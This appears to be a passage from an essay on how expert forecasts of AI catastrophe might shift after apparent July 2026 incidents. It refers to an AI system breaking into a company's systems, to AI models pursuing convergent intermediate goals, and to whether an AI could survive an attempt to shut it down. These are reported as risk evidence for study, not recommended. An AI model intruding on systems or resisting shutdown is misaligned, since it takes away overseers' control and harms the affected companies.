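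Sceptics may also say the incidents aren't the kind of case they had in mind. Breaking into a company's systems doesn't show that an AI system can survive an attempt to shut it down. The 2023 participants had also considered a weaker kind of evidence, at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing convergent intermediate goals. That evidence would not have changed the median estimate much in either group. Some participants thought these examples were too easy to produce, and one sceptic said they would only make people less willing to trust AI to act on its own.

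The incidents could reassure some people. Several concerned participants said a positive finding by METR would make them less worried, because it would mean the tests worked or that governments would respond. A sceptic likewise expected such a finding to lead to stronger safeguards. An engineer might conclude from the events of July that companies detect and contain such behaviour, while a theorist might conclude that they can't prevent it, and both might be responding sensibly to what happened.

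Asking people what would change their minds is a poor substitute for measuring whether their views change. In 2023, concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, but some lowered those estimates substantially within weeks as politicians began to pay attention to AI.

A survey run after the incidents would therefore need earlier answers from the same people. The 272 experts in the Delphi study of AI risks answered in late 2025, so their ratings could serve as a baseline, but the published data don't include academic discipline. AI Impacts' latest survey can't show any reaction to the incidents, because its answers date from December 2024.

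The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel would be more useful, because the researchers know each member's type of expertise. If the panel answered questions about AI-caused catastrophe before July 2026, asking the same members again would show whose estimates had changed most. But the panel has no separate group of alignment theorists, and any who join now can only try to remember what they believed before the attack.
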